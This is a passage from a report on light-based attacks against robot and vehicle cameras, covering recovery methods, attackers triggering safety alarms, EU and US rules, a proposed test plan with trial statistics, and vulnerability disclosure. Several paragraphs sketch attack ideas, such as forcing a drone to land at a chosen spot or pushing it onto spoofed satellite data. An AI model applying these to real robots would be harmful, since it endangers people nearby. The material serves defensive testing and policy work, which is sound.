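A fixed arm is the easiest robot to keep safe because, unlike a walking humanoid, it can usually stop within a fraction of a second and stay there. It should not automatically open its gripper, because it might drop what it is holding. A car is also safe once it has stopped in a suitable place, but getting there takes time. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 108 km/h takes 10 seconds and 150 m, and the car has to do this without relying on the suspect camera.

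A drone has to keep correcting its position even while hovering. If it relies on motion sensors alone, an uncorrected acceleration error a makes it drift by ½at² over time t. With an error of 0.05 m/s², it drifts 2.5 m in 10 seconds and 10 m in 20 seconds. Misjudging its tilt by 0.3° has the same effect. Descending from 20 m at 2 m/s takes 10 seconds, so even an immediate landing could end 2.5 m from the intended spot, which may be acceptable over an empty field but not in a corridor.

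Some robots can replace a false measurement and continue their task. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues built "software sensors", which use a model of the robot to predict what an attacked sensor should measure. These can replace the sensor for a short time, but the model cannot predict a person stepping into the robot's path.

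When its software check found tampering, the QCar switched to a backup perception program and kept driving. It was moving at about 0.33 m/s and still stopped at a stop sign. Switching programs would not help against a laser if the backup program used the same dazzled camera.

Wang and colleagues' software for robot arms responds by removing the suspicious parts of the picture from the model's processing. It starts with the parts that contribute most to the mismatch and stops when the mismatch is small enough or it reaches a set limit. This lets the arm continue, but it could also hide an object the arm needs to see.

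Another approach is to limit a robot's movements without first identifying which sensor is giving false data. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) proposes a filter for drones that does not assume in advance that any particular sensor is reliable, and changes flight commands when necessary to keep the drone safe. The theory covers linear systems, and the paper applies it to drones through a simplified model, so the safety guarantee depends on how accurately that model describes the drone.

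### When an attacker wants the alarm

A robot that stops at every alarm is easy to disable, because any light that triggers the detector will stop it. The attacker doesn't have to create a convincing false object or control the robot's path. A more sensitive detector makes this easier. If it detects 99% of laser attacks, 99% of those attacks will stop the robot.

Attackers can already trigger a drone's emergency responses by interfering with its radio link. Sharifi and colleagues describe how losing the link can make a drone hover, return home or land, and cite demonstrations in which modest interference forced commercial drones into such emergency modes. If an optical alarm also made a delivery drone land immediately, a thief could set off the alarm to bring the drone down at a chosen spot.

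An alarm can also make a robot rely on a weaker sensor. In its default mode, PX4 may reset its position to satellite data when it has no other position source. An attacker who makes the drone reject its cameras could then mislead it with false satellite signals. Turning a camera off after an alarm is therefore risky unless the robot has another sensor it can trust.

An attacker gains less from setting off an alarm if the robot's response is graded. After a weak alarm, the robot can slow down, keep farther from people and compare readings from its other sensors. Halving a drone's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. For the X10, slowing from full speed to half speed reduces it from 15.5 m to about 3.9 m. If the alarm was false, the drone has lost only a little time. It should land or stop completely only if independent sensors confirm the problem, or if it can no longer measure enough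 to move safely.

An attacker could still slow such a robot by keeping the light on it. Moving out of the light would help if the robot's other sensors show a clear route. A drone could back away along the path it has just flown, and an arm could retreat through space that was free a moment earlier. Someone may have stepped into that space since, so the robot should move slowly.

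## Standards, legal duties and security tests for robot cameras

As of December 2026, none of the main laws and standards for robots, drones and cars specifically requires manufacturers to test cameras against attacks that use light. Several require protection from malicious interference in general, but their detailed provisions mostly cover software intrusions or accidental failures, and often leave out physical attacks on cameras.

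### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers robot arms and many ground robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes aircraft and most household appliances, so lawyers may disagree about whether it covers a humanoid sold only for home use.

The regulation requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Dazzling a robot arm's camera so that the arm hits someone fits this wording. Each published attack makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that such attacks are unforeseeable.

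Another provision requires that external radiation not interfere with a machine's operation. Light is radiation, so a literal reading covers interference from both lasers and low sun. But the 2006 directive already contained this requirement, long before many robots relied on cameras to move around, and it is unclear whether authorities would apply it to a dazzled camera.

The regulation sets goals and leaves the test methods to standards. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 50742 is meant to be that standard for malicious interference. The draft, CENELEC's *prEN 50742* (2025), applies to software, data and hardware that can transmit signals or data, if they could affect safety. It sets requirements for interfaces, cryptography, records of interventions and software versions.

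According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft of the standard was in its last vote on 5 October 2026. The draft's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled crane. A manufacturer could include a camera in the threat analysis because it transmits data. However, the draft has no section on optical tests, and cryptography can't detect a false image that the robot's own camera recorded.

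Some machines also need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether products meet EU law. These include machines with "self-evolving" safety functions based on machine learning. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports industry associations' complaint that the meaning of "self-evolving" was unsettled. The definition matters for cameras because many robots detect people with a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, and such a network may not count as self-evolving.

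By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, according to the legal text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

One of these requirements, Article 15 of the AI Act, calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. An adversarial patch fits that description. The article is probably the clearest basis in EU law for a future camera test, but the Commission could instead copy its general wording and let manufacturers choose the tests.

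### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, which includes most robots. It excludes products certified under aviation law, but small drones rarely need such a certificate. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

One part of the law, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, has applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. It also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). The first report is due within 24 hours. A laboratory demonstration is not active exploitation, so a published light attack would not trigger this duty by itself.

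From December 2027, manufacturers must also test the security of their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that they must generally support a product for at least five years. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It does not specify whether a lamp or a striped poster counts as a cyber threat, and manufacturers would benefit from a narrow interpretation.

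### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

ISO 10218-1 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The third edition (ISO, 2025) added cybersecurity requirements, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The standard has a clause on electromagnetic compatibility but none on optical interference. It also assumes a workplace that excludes the public, where attackers would have less opportunity than in a shop or hospital.

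ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, with a wider consultation and vote to come, so it is very unlikely to have been finished by December. It covers humanoids in industrial workplaces but not in homes or public places.

The draft excludes hazards from "hazardous non-ionizing radiation", which could include strong laser light. The exclusion probably does not cover weak pulsed lamps or repeated patterns, although either might make a humanoid misplace a foot. The final standard could therefore include tests with such lamps and patterns without changing its scope.

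A test for balancing robots should also cover how the robot responds to an alarm. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and allows it to trigger protective movements. This allows a humanoid to finish a step before it stops.

### Drone rules and car standards

EU rules for small drones barely address false images. They require some drone classes to have a radio link protected against unauthorized access, but this doesn't stop someone from showing the camera a false image. For certain small drones that follow people, the rules set a maximum distance of 50 m from the pilot but no minimum, so they don't address attacks such as FlyTrap, which draws the drone closer.

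Operators of riskier drone flights must take measures against "unlawful interference", a term broad enough to include laser attacks, but they usually can't change the camera or its software.

In the United States, small drones flown under Part 107 rules generally need no design approval, but the pilot must check before each flight that the drone is safe to fly. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108 rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, including cybersecurity requirements aimed mainly at preventing unauthorized electronic access. US law also makes it a crime to point a laser at an aircraft, which may deter some attackers but doesn't set a security test for manufacturers.

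Two standards are relevant to car manufacturers. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity and requires a threat analysis, but it leaves the list of threats to the manufacturer, so a team may overlook attacks that use light. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun, and excludes cybersecurity threats. Which standard applies to glare can therefore depend on whether someone caused it deliberately, and different engineering teams may handle the two cases.

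| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Testing against hostile light |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers must consider foreseeable attacks; no light test prescribed |
| EN 50742 | Final draft, in its last vote in October | Not asked |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026; most duties from December 2027 | Security tests required from 2027; light not mentioned |
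| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Published; voluntary | No specific test; manufacturers may add one |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | No requirement in force |
| EU rules for small drones; US Part 107 | In force | Not asked |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published | Depends on the manufacturer's threat analysis |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Natural light only; attacks out of scope |

### A common test plan

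Manufacturers have no common method for testing the security of their cameras, and researchers use such different conditions that buyers can't compare the results. One test plan could suit all robots if testers adapted the distances and tasks to each machine.

| Part of the plan | What to include |
|---|---|
| Attack types | Steady and pulsed light; repeated patterns and printed patches; moving patterns; written commands; an altered lens cover |
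| Surrounding light | Near darkness, a dim room, a normally lit room, an overcast day and full sun |
| Distance | Arm's length where strangers can come that close; half, once and twice the robot's stopping distance |
| Speed | Slow movement and the highest speed in normal use |
| Closed-loop tasks | Drone: hold position, follow a person, stop for an obstacle. Humanoid: climb and descend stairs, stop for a person. Arm: handle objects beside a dummy hand. Car: keep its lane, stop for a dummy |
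| Controls | No interference; steady light of the same average brightness; an ordinary object in place of the patch; low sun, flickering lamps and a dirty lens |
| Measures of harm | Contact with a dummy, impact speed and force, falls, dropped loads, closest approach to a person |
| Measures of usefulness | Completed tasks, unnecessary stops, time to recover |

Stopping distance is a better guide than a fixed number of metres. By the earlier estimate, a Skydio X10 needs about 17 m to stop at full speed and less than 20 cm at 1 m/s. A false image created 5 m before a real obstacle would be far more dangerous at full speed than at 1 m/s.

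As in earlier experiments, the controls help show what caused a failure. Tests in low sun and under flickering lamps are also useful to the manufacturer, even if nobody attacks the robot.

Kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed, is one simple measure of possible harm. The 2.11 kg X10 has about 270 joules at 16 m/s and about 9.5 joules at 3 m/s. US rules for some drones that fly over people limit the injury from an impact to what a rigid object would cause by transferring about 15 joules of kinetic energy.

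Testers should run the attacks and controls in random order, because sunlight and battery charge change during the day. They should also redesign the attacks once they know how the robot's defence works, as He and colleagues did with their scratch attacks. Early tests need dummies, nets and a safety harness. The published report can give the failure rate for each condition but leave out the settings that would help someone repeat the attack.

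### How many trials are enough

Robot experiments often include only five or ten trials per condition. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, testers set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials this gives 25.9%. A robot that fails one trial in four would still pass all ten in about one series out of 18.

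| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total to show the same. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, which works well for 30 or more trials.

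Comparing an attack with a control also takes many trials. Suppose a robot fails 5% of the time normally and 15% of the time under attack. Testers would need about 140 trials with the attack and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Even a failure rate of 1% per attack may be too high, because an attacker can try again. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Repeated trials in one room with the same light are not fully independent, so 300 of them provide less evidence about the failure rate than 300 trials in varied places.

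Testing the full plan to this standard would take 2,800 hours. Seven attack types (counting steady light, pulsed light, repeated patterns and printed patches separately), five light levels, four distances and two speeds make 280 combinations, and 300 trials of each come to 84,000 trials at two minutes per trial. A shorter approach is to run ten trials of each combination and then 300 new trials of each of the five worst. This takes 4,300 trials, or about 143 hours. It could miss a rare failure in a condition that looked safe in the first ten trials, but it would find the large weaknesses that most published attacks exploit.

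### What happens after researchers report a flaw

Manufacturers do not always agree that accepting a false image as real is a security flaw. In 2019, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel told Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, that its device had accepted projected road signs as real. Mobileye replied that this was not a vulnerability, because the system had recognized an image of a sign.

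This reply has some logic, since the software worked as designed. But a driver needs to know whether there is a real sign by the road, and a system that can't tell has a safety problem, whatever the manufacturer calls it. A company that sees no vulnerability also has little reason to issue a fix or warn its customers.

Companies can also be slow to respond to software flaws. Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 about the flaws that let an attacker take over its robots by radio. Unitree stopped replying in July, and the researchers published their findings in September. The company then said it had fixed most of the flaws. Unitree could send its customers an update, but a fault in a lens, a shutter or the spacing of two cameras may require new hardware.

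From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a policy for handling vulnerability reports and an address where researchers can send them. A robot manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a camera it has bought must report it to the camera's manufacturer. These duties should also help with attacks that use light, provided that authorities treat such attacks as exploiting vulnerabilities.

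### Closed camera firmware

A camera's firmware, the software built into it, often sets the exposure, merges images and calculates depth before the robot's own software receives any data. When this firmware is closed, outside researchers can see only its output, so Domeke and colleagues could not trace the cause of their dark images.

Closed firmware also makes faults harder to fix. A robot manufacturer that wants to discard corrupted exposures has to wait for the camera's manufacturer to release an update, and that company may sell the same model for uses where the fault hardly matters. An update can also change how the camera responds to light, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

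Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep their image processing secret, because it is valuable to competitors and its details could help attackers. But the DoubleStar and FLASH attacks worked without those details, so secrecy gives limited protection against simple attacks and makes them harder to diagnose.

Camera manufacturers could solve much of this problem without publishing their source code by adding a test mode that provides the separate exposures, their exact times, a list of saturated pixels and the firmware version. Independent laboratories could use it under a confidentiality agreement. The Machinery Regulation already requires some machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but the data is only for authorities to check compliance, so it does not help outside researchers.

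### The case for and against binding tests

People who share a pavement or hospital corridor with a robot did not choose it and can't inspect its cameras. Voluntary tests do little to protect them, because a manufacturer can choose easy conditions or keep bad results private. A binding test would allow robots to be compared, and its control runs in natural light would reveal faults that cause accidents even without an attacker.

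Cost is the main objection. In a dispute over the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions, industry associations put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million per platform architecture, IBF Solutions reports. That figure is not specific to camera tests. A fixed cost of €1 million would add €100 to each robot in a series of 10,000 and €5,000 to each in a series of 200. The European Union estimates that about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

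The associations asked to delay the provisions until December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that companies which had done nothing would not act if given more time. That may be true of some, but it does not help manufacturers that want to comply and have no recognized method to follow. The Commission foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its expert group's April 2026 meeting (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026).

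A fixed test can also give false assurance, because developers may train a robot on the listed attacks and leave it vulnerable to others. Any list written into law would soon be out of date. There is little evidence so far that criminals attack robot cameras with light, so manufacturers might prevent more injuries by spending money on brakes, softer surfaces or ordinary software security instead of these tests.

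These objections are strongest against a long list of laser tests for every machine, and weaker against a short binding test for robots that work among the public. The short test would be limited to natural glare, flicker, repeated patterns and printed signs, which robots will meet anyway and which testers can reproduce without exotic equipment. The law could require the test and leave the list of attacks to a standard that experts revise regularly, with some patterns kept secret until the day of the test. A fenced factory arm could remain subject to its manufacturer's own risk assessment.
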